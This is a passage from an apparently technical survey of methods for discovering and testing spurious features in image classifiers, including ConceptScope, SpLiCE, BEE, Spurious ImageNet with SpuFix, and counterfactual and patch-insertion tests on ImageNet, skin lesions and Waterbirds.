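| Nearly even contexts | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.022 |

In the first row the mean is 0.020 and the standard deviation is 0.020, so the cut-off is 0.040 and only the beach exceeds it. In the second row the contexts are almost equally strong, but the beach still exceeds the cut-off because the standard deviation is much smaller. The rule finds whatever stands out within a class, even slightly. Across the datasets in the paper, the rule flagged an average of 2.45 concepts per class.

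The rule also doesn't compare classes. ImageNet has many dog breeds, and grass may be a common background for most of them. ConceptScope could then flag grass for each breed, even though grass would help little in telling the breeds apart. A user who wants features that predict the label would also have to compare a concept's strength across classes.

ConceptScope's assumption about frequency is nearly the opposite of Chen and colleagues' rule for concept circuits, under which a feature is spurious if the network relies on it but it rarely appears with the class. Yet both methods single out graffiti for "freight car", possibly because Chen and colleagues also counted images from two collections besides ImageNet, where graffiti may be less common.

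### Audits that start from words: SpLiCE and Lg

ConceptScope learns its concepts first and names them afterwards. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, start from a fixed vocabulary. They took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of a large web dataset, after removing near-duplicates. With the phrases' CLIP embeddings as the columns of a matrix C, SpLiCE describes an image embedding z by the weights w that minimise

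‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with no weight below zero.

The formula resembles the autoencoder's, but the dictionary C is fixed. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) draws the same contrast between SpLiCE and methods that learn their dictionary. An image usually gets between 5 and 20 phrases, and averaging their weights over all the images in a class shows which phrases are typical of that class.

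In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, SpLiCE ranked "bra" and "swimwear" among the ten strongest concepts for the class "woman". The only clothing words among the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues checked the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. SpLiCE also linked ImageNet's monarch butterflies with "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the class's validation images contained purple flowers. However, SpLiCE doesn't separate core features from context, so a person still has to decide that the flowers, unlike the wings, are spurious.

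Zhao, Kumano and Yamasaki (2024), in *Language-guided Detection and Mitigation of Unknown Dataset Bias*, take their words from captions, as B2T does, but their method, which later papers call Lg, captions every training image. GPT-4 then proposes keywords that seem unusually common in one class. To check a keyword w for class c, Lg computes

specificity(w, c) = sim(w, images of c) − average of sim(w, images of c′) over all other classes c′,

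where sim is the average CLIP similarity. In a dataset of faces labelled by gender, for example, this removes "people", which fits both classes equally well.

Averaging can hide rare features. Suppose a feeder appears in 2% of a class's images and raises those images' similarity to the word "feeder" by 0.10. The class average rises by only 0.002, which could easily be lost among other differences between classes. Păduraru and colleagues make this criticism of both SpLiCE and Lg.

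### From a skewed dataset to a classifier

All three audits measure only the images, so they cannot show whether a given classifier has learned a skew they find. A classifier trained on the sea turtle images could rely on the beach, or on the shell if that is easier to learn.

*ConceptScope* connects its concepts to actual classifiers in one experiment. The paper divides ImageNet's validation images by whether the target and bias concepts are stronger or weaker than average for the class, then tests 34 trained networks on each group. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, somewhat lower when only the target concept was, lower still when only the bias concept was, and lowest when neither was. The order was the same on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes.

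One would expect this pattern if the networks use context, but images with an unusual context may also be harder for other reasons. A turtle underwater, for example, can be blurred or far away. The comparison also combines many classes and concepts, so a developer has to examine a particular network to find out whether it relies on beaches to recognise turtles.

### BEE: reading a linear layer's weights

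Păduraru and colleagues posted their method, BEE (Bridging Explainability and Embeddings), in 2024 and revised it for a conference in 2026. For images, it has six steps:

1. **Caption.** A captioning model describes every training image.
2. **Extract.** A keyword extractor selects the 256 highest-ranked phrases at each of two length settings, three words and five.
3. **Filter.** A language model, Llama 3.1, removes anything that names a class. In a dataset of dog breeds, for instance, "a golden retriever with a bone" becomes "bone". BEE then checks the phrases against WordNet, a database that records which words name kinds of other things, and removes class words that the model missed.
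4. **Train.** BEE trains a single linear layer on CLIP's image embeddings. The weights of each class start at the CLIP embedding of the class name.
5. **Score.** It compares the trained weights with the embedding of each remaining phrase.
6. **Cut.** It keeps the phrases at the top of each class's ranking.

For Waterbirds, 294 phrases remained after filtering. For ImageNet, where BEE used only WordNet as a filter, 368,170 remained.

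Before training, the layer classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. Each training update then adds or subtracts multiples of training images, as in the earlier logistic example, which moves the weights towards whatever separates the classes. If every waterbird in the dataset is on water, the updates move the "waterbird" weights towards both birds and water. With no counterexamples to move them back, the trained weights reflect the reliance on water.

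Each image also moves the weights in proportion to its remaining error, so an unusual image that the layer fits poorly can have more influence than it would in a simple average. This is one reason to expect BEE to find some rare features that an audit would miss, if the captions mention them.

### A worked example of the score

Let wₖ be the trained weights of class k and M(c) the CLIP embedding of phrase c. BEE's score is

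s(k, c) = wₖ · M(c) − min over all classes k′ of wₖ′ · M(c).

The subtraction removes phrases that are about equally similar to every class. Here is an example with three classes, two phrases and invented similarities:

| Phrase | Hummingbird | Bee | Freight car | Lowest | Score for "hummingbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red feeder | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Sunny day | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

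Raw similarity to "hummingbird" would be almost the same for "red feeder" and "a sunny day". The score ranks "red feeder" much higher because "a sunny day" fits the freight car nearly as well as the hummingbird.

A phrase needs only one dissimilar class to get a high score, so it can score well for several classes at once. "Red feeder" scores 0.22 − 0.04 = 0.18 for "bee". Subtracting the average of the other classes, as Lg does, would give 0.17 for "hummingbird" and only 0.05 for "bee". Using the minimum makes it easier to find a spurious feature that two classes share, such as the water jets of fireboats and fountains, but it also makes the lists less specific. In BEE's ImageNet results, "crayons" and "markers" appear for both "ballpoint pen" and "eraser".

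With two classes, the score is the difference between two similarities, so a phrase that counts for one class counts equally against the other.

BEE chooses the number of phrases to keep automatically. It sorts a class's scores from highest to lowest, smooths them, and draws a straight line from the first to the last. The cut is where the scores fall furthest below the line. Suppose the scores are as follows, with no smoothing:

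| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Straight line | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.164 | 0.116 | 0.068 | 0.020 |
| Line minus score | 0 | −0.028 | 0.084 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0 |

The largest gap is at rank 3, so BEE keeps three phrases. The third is already below the sharp drop, so the rule can let in a weak candidate. But the rule adapts to each class, while a fixed number of phrases would be too many for some classes and too few for others.

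### What the vocabulary leaves out

BEE can't find a concept that is missing from its list of phrases, however strongly the classifier relies on it. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that captioning models miss details and that this limits what BEE can discover.

*ConceptScope* measured how much captions miss. On six datasets with labelled attributes, such as textures, facial features and actions, it compared its units with captions from two models, and a language model judged whether each caption implied the attribute. On average, one model's captions revealed 37% of the attributes present and the other's revealed 59%, while ConceptScope's units detected 74%. Captions often described the image correctly but too generally. For example, one described a fishing man only as standing on a grassy bank. In a Waterbirds image with bamboo, one model mentioned no plants and the other wrote "tall,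 green grass".

The comparison somewhat favours ConceptScope, because it used labelled images to select the best unit for each attribute and set its threshold, while the captions were not tuned this way. Omissions in individual captions also matter less to BEE than you would expect from these figures. BEE doesn't use captions to decide which images contain bamboo, so the word only has to appear often enough for the keyword extractor to select it. But a feature rarely mentioned in captions may not reach the top 256 phrases, which limits BEE's advantage on rare features.

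Other sources of words have different gaps. SpLiCE's vocabulary has no phrases longer than two words and reflects what people write about on the web. Its descriptions of many ImageNet animals were poor because the vocabulary lacked their names, such as "red-breasted merganser", and adding the class names improved its accuracy considerably. Embeddings rebuilt from the vocabulary were often no closer to the originals than ones built from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think the lost information is mostly not about meaning, but an audit restricted to this vocabulary would still miss any visual pattern the words can't express.

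*Classifier to Bias* (Guimard, 2025) starts without a dataset. A language model uses a description of the classification task to propose possible biases and write captions, and the method then retrieves images to test those biases. The proposals could include features that are absent from the training images, but the method tests only the biases that the language model proposes.

ConceptScope finds concepts without relying on words, but it still depends on what CLIP represents. It was less accurate on textures and emotions than on ordinary objects. For medical images, the paper recommends training the autoencoder on images from that field, perhaps with a more suitable network than CLIP.

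### Which words belong to the class

Before scoring, BEE has to remove phrases that describe the object itself. *MAVias* (Sarridis, 2025) has a similar step. It extracts tags from an image, such as "chihuahua", "leash" and "pavement" for an image of a dog, and assesses which are relevant to the class. Both methods rely on a model for much of the judgement about what counts as spurious.

Language models can differ in which words they remove. Given a phrase about a yellow and black bird, Llama removed the colours, while GPT-3.5 kept them. If the colours stayed in the list, BEE could report a bird's plumage as a spurious feature. Llama kept the whole phrase "flying over the ocean", while GPT-3.5 kept only "ocean". These differences had little effect in a test that used BEE's phrases to help CLIP classify Waterbirds, where changing the language model altered worst-group accuracy by less than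 one percentage point.

WordNet's rules are clearer but leave gaps. BEE uses them to remove words for more general and more specific things than the class, so for "bird" it removes "animal" and "pelican". The check would keep "beak", which is neither. It also keeps things that merely resemble the class. The top phrase on BEE's ImageNet list for "bald eagle" is "osprey flying". An osprey is another bird of prey, so the phrase probably scores high because ospreys are similar to eagles, not because the two often appear together. The third phrase, "row of american flags", is a much more plausible spurious feature.

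Păduraru and colleagues reply that the external models only generate and filter candidates. The score comes from the geometry of the weights and phrases, which doesn't depend on those models. They report no sign that the filter removed too much, since BEE still found new shortcuts. They also report no large-scale sign that it removed too little, since adding the reported concepts to images made classifiers less accurate. But finding new shortcuts doesn't show how many others the filter removed. The image tests also covered only three ImageNet concepts, so they are weak evidence of how many of the remaining phrases are like "osprey flying".

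### Can a linear layer stand in for another network?

BEE inspects the deployed classifier only if that classifier is a linear layer on top of CLIP. Otherwise it inspects a substitute trained on the same data, and the deployed network may have learned different features. For instance, the network might have inherited a reliance on people from its pretraining, as in Salman and colleagues' experiments, and there would be no reason to expect the same reliance in the substitute.

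Păduraru and colleagues give two reasons for using a linear layer. First, earlier research found that core and spurious features tend to be linearly separable in a network's final embeddings, meaning that a weighted sum of an embedding's entries can indicate whether a feature is present. Second, sparse autoencoders can extract many recognisable features with a single layer. Both reasons support the claim that a linear layer can use such features, but they don't show that another network will give them the same weight.

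Tests on other classifiers give more direct evidence. Concepts that BEE found with CLIP also lowered the accuracy of independently trained ImageNet networks, though by very different amounts. BEE's lists are therefore a reasonable source of candidates for another network, but a developer would still need to test each candidate on that network.

### Associations that come from CLIP

CLIP learned from images and captions on the web, and it carries the associations it learned there into any dataset. *ConceptScope* reports a test in which 100 albatrosses were cut out of their photographs and pasted onto ocean and forest backgrounds. The images' average CLIP similarity to the word "albatross" was 0.281 with the ocean background and 0.252 with the forest, although the birds were the same.

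ConceptScope tries to limit the effect by using ratios between versions of the same image. On the ocean images, the alignment score was 1.05 for "seabird", 0.83 for "ocean" and 0.85 for "forest". On the forest images, the scores were 1.15, 0.88 and 0.84. The method therefore correctly classified both backgrounds as context, despite CLIP's bias toward the ocean. Three versions of CLIP trained on different data also largely agreed on which concepts were targets (Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, all three learned from images paired with text, so they could share some associations.

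BEE is more prone to this problem because its weights start at CLIP's embeddings of the class names. If "fire truck" is already close to "firefighter" in CLIP, the phrase may get a high score before any training. The score is computed from the final weights alone, so it doesn't measure how much they changed. Subtracting the same score computed from the starting weights would give a rough estimate of what training added, although a feature that CLIP already associated with the class could still affect the classifier.

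Păduraru and colleagues accept that separating the dataset's influence from CLIP's remains an open problem. They argue that most of BEE's findings come from the dataset, because it recovers the known correlations in Waterbirds and CelebA and because the concepts it finds in ImageNet also affect networks that never used CLIP. They add that BEE is meant to show what the trained classifier relies on, whatever the source. That is a good answer for someone planning to deploy the classifier, but the source matters to someone auditing the dataset, since removing firefighters from the training images would not remove an association already in CLIP.

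A spurious feature can also be missing from CLIP's embeddings. Păduraru and colleagues note that the embeddings mainly represent what an image is about and may lose low-level pixel details. A network trained directly on the pixels could use such a detail, perhaps a faint pattern left by one type of camera, but a linear layer trained on CLIP's embeddings could not learn it.

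## Confirming a candidate, and the new failures found on ImageNet

A candidate is a guess about how a classifier would respond to a different picture. If "red feeder" ranks high for "hummingbird", then removing the feeder from a photograph should lower the hummingbird score, and a feeder with no bird might be labeled "hummingbird". To check this, researchers have to change the feature, leave the object as it was, and run the classifier again. Pairs of photographs that differ only in the feature are rare, so researchers alter images, search large collections for suitable ones, or generate new ones.

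### Hiding part of a photograph

The simplest test is to cover, blur or add noise to the region where the candidate appears. If the probability of "hummingbird" drops from 0.9 to 0.5 when noise covers the feeder, the feeder was probably contributing to it. This test can't show that a feeder alone is enough for the model to predict "hummingbird", because the bird is still in view. Testing that requires hiding the bird instead.

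Neuhaus and colleagues raise several objections to such tests. Hiding an object precisely requires either a pixel-by-pixel outline, which takes a lot of work to draw, or a heatmap, which may be wrong. Covering exactly the object leaves its outline visible, and a grey silhouette of a hummingbird still contains information about hummingbirds. Covering a rectangle around it removes the shape but can also hide much of the background. They add that earlier researchers put noise on core and on spurious regions of ImageNet pictures and saw no significant difference in classification performance. Networks also don't usually train on pictures with holes or patches of noise, so the damage itself may lower the score. Corrupting an equally large region elsewhere in the picture would help measure that effect.

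Vision transformers allow another option because they turn each patch of an image into a token (a list of numbers) and can process a picture with some tokens missing. A tester can therefore remove the feeder's tokens without leaving a grey patch. The positions of the missing tokens may still reveal a shape, though, and a single patch can contain both a beak and part of a feeder. The method also doesn't work for networks such as ResNet-50, which need a complete grid of pixels.

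### Photographs of the feature alone

Neuhaus and colleagues look for real photographs that show the feature without the object. If a classifier assigns these photographs to the class, they define the feature as harmful. Because the photographs are unaltered, a mask or added noise cannot have caused the error.

Neuhaus and colleagues searched OpenImages, which has 9 million photographs, by sorting it by αₗ, the contribution of a neural PCA component to the class's logit. In a first demonstration, they went through the top 625 photographs that their robust network assigned to the class. They kept those that did not show the object and that three ordinary networks assigned to the same class. This left between 77 photographs (for "hummingbird") and 179 (for "freight car"). Many of the 77 showed red flowers rather than feeders, so the component responds to more than its name suggests, which would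 have been hard to tell from a few training images of birds at feeders. The flowers were common partly because OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, so they added feeder photographs from Flickr.

They then built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, in four steps:

1. They chose 100 of their 322 spurious features, each from a different class.
2. For each feature, they took the OpenImages photographs that at least two of four networks assigned to the class, and sorted them by αₗ. The four were the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B.
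3. Two people sorted the photographs into those with the object, those with only the spurious feature, and those too unlike the feature to be useful.
4. They kept 75 photographs per feature that both people had judged to show only the spurious feature.

None of the 7,500 photographs shows the object, so a perfect classifier would never predict the object's class. The other 222 features have no such test set.

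### The AUC score, and what it hides

For each class k, the score compares the spurious photographs with ImageNet's own validation images of the class, using the probability pₖ that the network assigns to the class:

AUC = P( pₖ(image with the object) > pₖ(image with only the feature) ),

where the two images are drawn at random. A score of 1 means that every real hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird probability than every empty feeder. A score of 0.5 means that the probability doesn't separate the two sets at all, and a score below 0.5 means that the empty feeders usually get the higher probability.

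A network can have a high AUC and still make many mistakes. Suppose it gives three photographs of hummingbirds probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 for the class "hummingbird", and gives three photographs of feeders 0.90, 0.55 and 0.10. The hummingbird photograph has the higher probability in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. But the network would still label two of the three feeders "hummingbird", because their probabilities for that class are above one half and no other class can have a higher one.

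For "quill", where the spurious feature is handwriting, a large ConvNeXt has an AUC of 0.93 but labels over 70% of the photographs "quill" (the paper gives both 71% and 76%). For "puck", it has an AUC of 0.69 and labels all of the photographs "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues explain that pucks are tiny or invisible in the training images, while the players and the edge of the rink fill the picture, so the network never learned what a puck looks like.

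### Results for different networks

The main results are averages over the 100 classes. ImageNet-1k is the usual version of ImageNet, and ImageNet-21k is a larger one with about 21,000 classes. The last column gives the score after SpuFix, a repair that the same paper introduces.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
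| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-1k | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.943 | 0.943 |

More accurate networks tend to score higher, with clear exceptions. For example, the ResNet-101 is more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 but scores 0.10 lower. Neuhaus and colleagues see no consistent advantage for transformers over convolutional networks.

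Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised the ConvNeXt-L's score from 0.803 to 0.910. One likely reason is that bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own classes in ImageNet-21k, so training penalises the network for confusing them with hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 classes removes some of the benefit. One vision transformer's score, for example, fell from 0.931 to 0.917. The paper's text says that the Swin transformers follow the same pattern, but Swin-B's reported score rose from 0.808 when trained only on ImageNet-21k to 0.877 after fine-tuning.

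Even with pretraining, the AUC after fine-tuning can still be as low as 0.5 for some classes, such as "bakery", "flagpole", "wing" and "pole". These results date from 2023, so they don't cover networks released since.

### Choosing photographs that already fool classifiers

Spurious ImageNet includes only photographs that at least two of four networks had already misclassified, so it is a poor guide to how often a feature causes errors. Suppose two or more of the networks misclassify only 100 of 1,000 photographs of empty feeders. The dataset's 75 photographs would come from those 100, and the scores would be the same as if two or more networks had misclassified all 1,000.

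The published scores show little sign that the four networks used to select the photographs did worse than others, even though the selection used their mistakes. The robust ResNet-50 that helped to choose the photographs scored 0.630, and another robust ResNet-50, from Singla and Feizi's work, scored 0.651. ConvNeXt-B, which also helped, scored 0.802, and ConvNeXt-L, which didn't, scored 0.803. The mistakes therefore generalise at least to closely related networks.

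A very different network could still have an unfair advantage. If it mistook feeders for hummingbirds in other photographs, such as those with plain glass feeders, Spurious ImageNet would contain few of the pictures it gets wrong. A newer model with a high score avoids these particular mistakes but might make others.

Neuhaus and colleagues did one small test without this selection. They collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, buildings by canals (for "gondola") and US flags (for "flagpole"), without using any network's predictions or components. The robust ResNet-50 gave the spurious label to 6 of the bird feeder photographs, 8 of the canal photographs and 7 of the flag photographs, or 21 of 30 in total. This rate is too high for selection to explain the whole problem. But people still picked the photographs, the test covers only three of the 100 classes, and this network has the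 lowest score in the table.

### SpuFix: subtracting the feature from the score

Since a class's logit is the sum of the contributions αₗ(x) and a constant, one can simply remove the positive contributions of the components that people have marked as spurious:

fₖ^SpuFix(x) = fₖ(x) − Σₗ max(αₗ(x), 0),

where the sum covers only the spurious components of class k. This needs no retraining and no new labels. SpuFix leaves negative contributions alone because they may have a different meaning. A low value for the feeder component, for instance, might represent something other than the absence of a feeder.

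Here is an example with invented logits:

| Photograph | "Hummingbird" logit | Feeder contribution | Logit after SpuFix | Highest other logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty feeder | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Hummingbird at a feeder | 15 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Hummingbird in the air | 10 | −1 | 10 | 6 |

Only the first prediction changes. A hummingbird mostly hidden behind a feeder could also lose its correct label if the feeder had provided most of the evidence.

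SpuFix raised the robust network's mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763. AUC improved in 95 of the 100 classes, and by at least 0.1 in 49. For "bookshop", where the spurious feature is a shopfront, it rose from 0.332 to 0.932. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. Neuhaus and colleagues consider this rather positive, because some of the lost correct answers had relied on spurious features. In classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", the object is often not visible in the cropped test image.

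However, the improvement on Spurious ImageNet is partly due to how the dataset was built. Its photographs were chosen for their high αₗ, which is the quantity SpuFix removes. The 30 independently collected photographs are therefore better evidence. On those, the number of spurious labels fell from 21 to 7, and the average probability of "flagpole" for the flags fell from 0.70 to 0.05.

To use SpuFix on another network, one has to find the matching direction in that network's features. Let ψ̃ₖ(x) be the other network's weighted features for class k, centred by subtracting their average over the class. The direction is

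b = Σₛ αₗ(xₛ) ψ̃ₖ(xₛ), scaled to length 1,

summed over the class's training images. Images in which the robust network detects a lot of feeder pull b strongly towards their own features, so b points towards whatever the other network computes when a feeder is present. If a class has several spurious features, their directions may overlap, and SpuFix allows for this so that it doesn't subtract the same evidence twice.

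The transferred version helps less. ConvNeXt-L gained 0.016 and BEiT-L 0.006, while their accuracy stayed the same. This may be because these networks already relied less on the features, or because b is only an approximate match. Neuhaus and colleagues recommend SpuFix for any ImageNet model because it has almost no drawbacks. That is reasonable, but it leaves most of the problem in place for strong networks.

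### Generated scenes: a peafowl among firemen

Real photographs of unusual combinations are hard to find, so Păduraru and colleagues tested three candidates from BEE, their search of a linear layer on CLIP, on images generated with FLUX.1-dev. They generated 1,000 pictures of an object alone and 1,000 of the same object with the candidate feature, and checked them by hand. They expected the feature to make the classifier predict a class that was not in the picture.

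| Object | Added feature | Expected wrong class | Accuracy, before → after | Wrong class predicted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | Fire truck | 100.0% → 5.3% | 0% → 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | A man reading a newspaper | Crossword | 47.5% → 0.9% | 0% → 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | American lobster | 99.8% → 10.6% | 0% → 37.2% |

Spurious ImageNet tests whether a feature is enough for a classifier to predict a class when the class's object is absent. These pictures instead contain an object that the classifier normally recognises, so they test whether adding the feature makes it predict the feature's class instead.

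A fall in accuracy alone would be weak evidence, since a crowded scene makes any object harder to recognise. How often the network predicts the expected wrong class is more informative. Clutter might make a network miss a peafowl, but it has no obvious reason to make the network predict "fire truck" 93% of the time. Replacing the firemen with an equal number of farmers would be a further control.

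The other two cases are less clear. The classifier recognised the hairless dog in fewer than half of the pictures even without the newspaper, and a newspaper may contain a crossword. Shrimp resemble lobsters, so the label "American lobster" could come from an ordinary confusion between two crustaceans. About half of the pictures with shrimp received neither the correct label nor the expected wrong one.

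Păduraru and colleagues chose these three cases themselves from lists that cover 1,000 classes, so other candidates might have much weaker effects.

They also ran the peafowl and Bernese pictures through many other ImageNet networks. Accuracy on peafowl with firemen ranged from 4.6% for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to 99.6% for three large RegNets. The results look worse in the main text, where the best of the ten networks shown reaches only 81.5%. The published figures for these networks give only accuracy, so it is unclear how many of their mistakes were predictions of "fire truck".

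Training made a large difference even with the same architecture. One set of ResNet-50 weights scored 30.1% on peafowl with firemen and a newer set scored 80.1%, so a result for one ResNet-50 may not hold for another.

For two networks, accuracy on the Bernese mountain dog went up when shrimp and pasta were in the picture. For one large RegNet it rose from 54.4% to 67.8%. Shrimp are unlikely to help a network recognise dogs, so the two sets of pictures probably differ in other ways, such as the dog's pose or size. This is a general weakness of generating each scene from scratch, because the generator may change several things when the prompt changes only one.

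### Do generated pictures represent real ones?

Păduraru and colleagues argue that generator artefacts can't explain the failures, because the classifier recognised every generated peafowl that appeared without firemen. This rules out a general problem with the generated pictures, but the failures might still come from how the generator composes scenes with firemen, for example if it usually places them in front of the bird.

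A smaller test with another generator suggests that composition does matter. ChatGPT-4o generated 20 pictures of a peafowl alone and 20 of a peafowl with a firefighter. Accuracy fell from 100% on the first set to 50% on the second, and every mistake was "fire truck", which supports the candidate. But accuracy on FLUX's pictures was only 5.3%, and chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, even with only 20 pictures. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size depends on who or what makes the pictures.

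They also searched Google News for real photographs and report the same statistics as for ChatGPT-4o, but do not give the number of images. They relied on generated pictures because someone has to find, license and label each real photograph by hand.

Editing an existing photograph is a compromise between the two. Neuhaus and colleagues adapted a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add a spurious feature to a photograph while preserving its overall structure, so the before and after pictures are more alike than two scenes generated separately.

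### Letting the classifier guide the change: watermarks on apples

A visual counterfactual is a slightly altered picture that the classifier assigns to a different class. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, compute one by starting from a photograph x₀ and looking for the nearby image that most increases the log-probability of a target class k:

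x̂ = argmax log pₖ(x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖₁.₅ ≤ ε.

The search adds whatever the network associates with the target class, so nobody has to name a candidate in advance. Using "Granny Smith", a green apple, as the target, Boreiko and colleagues found that watermarks are a spurious feature for that class because of a bias in the training images.

The unusual exponent of 1.5 determines how the changes spread over the picture. Changing one pixel value by 4 gives a distance of 4 under any exponent, but the distance for changing four values by 1 each depends on the exponent. Under the ordinary Euclidean distance (exponent 2) it is 2, so the search tends to make small changes everywhere, including in the background. With exponent 1 it is 4, and the search often changes a few pixels to extreme colours. With exponent 1.5 it is about 2.5, which produces changes that are more concentrated than with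 exponent 2 but still recognisable.

The altered pictures don't look very natural. In a study with 94 target images, 18 machine-learning researchers judged 38.2% of the pictures made with exponent 1.5 to be realistic, compared with 33.8% for exponent 2 and 23.5% for exponent 1.

A counterfactual is direct evidence about the network that produced it, because it changes that network's output. But the search usually makes several changes to the image at once, so it may be unclear which one changed the output. Like the feature attack, the search also needs a robust network. Boreiko and colleagues therefore had to check separately whether their findings transferred to other ImageNet classifiers, and report that they did.

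### Inserting an artefact: coloured patches on skin images

When the feature is a separate object, such as a watermark or a sticker, a tester can paste it into a photograph without changing any other pixel. This avoids most of the problems with generated scenes.

In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) used this test on skin-lesion photographs from the ISIC archive. Some benign lesions have coloured calibration patches beside them, so a classifier may learn that a patch means "benign". S²COPE trains a vision-language model to write descriptions that distinguish an image from others. Its descriptions of 29,967 ISIC images included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although nobody had told the model about the patches.

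The classifier was a simple linear model that used the similarity between each image and the discovered phrases. When Xiang and colleagues inserted a patch into images of malignant lesions that it had classified correctly, it got 74.9% of them wrong. Mistaking a malignant lesion for a benign one is the more dangerous error, since a doctor might dismiss a cancer as harmless.

They next removed 6,463 training images that appeared to contain a patch and retrained the classifier. The error rate after inserting a patch fell to 59.9%. Of the removed images, 95.5% did contain a patch, and the filter caught 83.4% of all the training images with patches. About 1,200 images with patches therefore remained in the training set, which may partly explain why the classifier still failed so often. Another possibility is that any foreign object next to a lesion disturbs this classifier. Pasting in a piece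 of ordinary skin the same size as the patch would distinguish between the two explanations.

The repair was less automatic than the discovery. Xiang and colleagues chose which phrases to filter on by ranking groups of phrases by how well they identified the archive's collection of benign lesions with patches, and keeping the top ten. This ranking required labels for the artefact that the method was meant to reveal. A hospital that didn't know about the patches would have the phrases, but someone would have to notice which of them mattered.

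### Which of these findings are new

A spurious feature can be new because the dataset's labels don't record it or because no researcher has reported it before. ImageNet's labels give only the class, so every spurious feature found there is new in the first sense. Researchers have to judge the second sense case by case, and a claim of novelty usually means only that earlier surveys missed the feature.

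| Feature and class | How researchers tested it | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Feeder, "hummingbird" | Real photographs of the feature alone | New in Neuhaus and colleagues; the earlier neuron survey found nothing for this class |
| Graffiti, "freight car" | Real photographs of the feature alone | New in Neuhaus and colleagues; later rediscovered by *ConceptScope* |
| Water jet, "fireboat" | Real photographs of the feature alone | Rediscovered; Salient ImageNet already had it |
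| Firemen, "fire truck" | Generated scenes | Apparently new in Păduraru and colleagues |
| Watermark, "Granny Smith" | Counterfactual images | New to the labels; unclear whether anyone had reported it before |
| Coloured patches, benign lesions | Inserted patches | Rediscovered by Xiang and colleagues, who cite papers from 2020 and 2021 on the same patches |

The skin-lesion patches are not new in either sense, because the archive already records which images come from the collection with patches. They are still a useful check on S²COPE, which found them without that record. Graffiti on freight cars is more credible as a spurious feature now that quite different kinds of search have found it, although they all used ImageNet images and could have picked up the same quirk of the dataset.

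*ConceptScope* also lists associations that it calls previously unrecognised. In its audits of ImageNet and the scene dataset SUN397, it links "bridegroom" with East Asian cultural settings and "ice skating rink" with New York City. On COCO, whose images can have several labels, it links birds with bird feeders and trees, cats with indoor settings, and dogs with couches and living rooms. These are findings about the datasets, and the paper doesn't confirm any of them for a particular network.

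The bridegroom example would also need a different test from the feeder example. Photographs of East Asian weddings without a groom would show whether the setting alone triggers the label. But the more serious harm might be that a classifier fails to recognise grooms in other settings. Measuring that would require photographs of grooms from many cultures, each labelled with where it was taken.

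## What discovery finds on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift

ImageNet has no labels for feeders or graffiti, so researchers had to confirm each candidate by experiment. Hand-built benchmarks offer a quicker check because their makers have already labelled one spurious feature in each. A discovery method that never sees those labels should find the backgrounds in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA's blond-hair task, and the furniture in MetaShift's cat pictures. Anything else it returns may be another spurious feature that the makers overlooked, or just another name for the one they labelled.

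### How closely the gradient method matches the labels

Vitry and colleagues ran their gradient method on ten trained networks for each dataset and compared the concepts it flagged with the annotated attribute. In each Waterbirds test image, a concept is either active or inactive, and the background is either land or water. The Matthews correlation coefficient, ignoring its sign, measures how well two such yes-or-no variables agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When both variables split the images in half, the coefficient is the difference between the concept's activation rates on the two backgrounds, so a concept that is active in 70% of the land images and 30% of the water images has a coefficient of 0.4.

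| Dataset | Flagged concepts per network | Mean correlation, flagged concepts | Mean correlation, other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.3 | 0.389 | 0.154 |
| CelebA | 3.2 | 0.163 | 0.124 |

These means include only correlations that passed a significance test, which was easy to pass. About 97% of the flagged concepts passed, as did more than three-quarters of the others. With Waterbirds' 5,794 test images, even a correlation of about 0.03 would pass.

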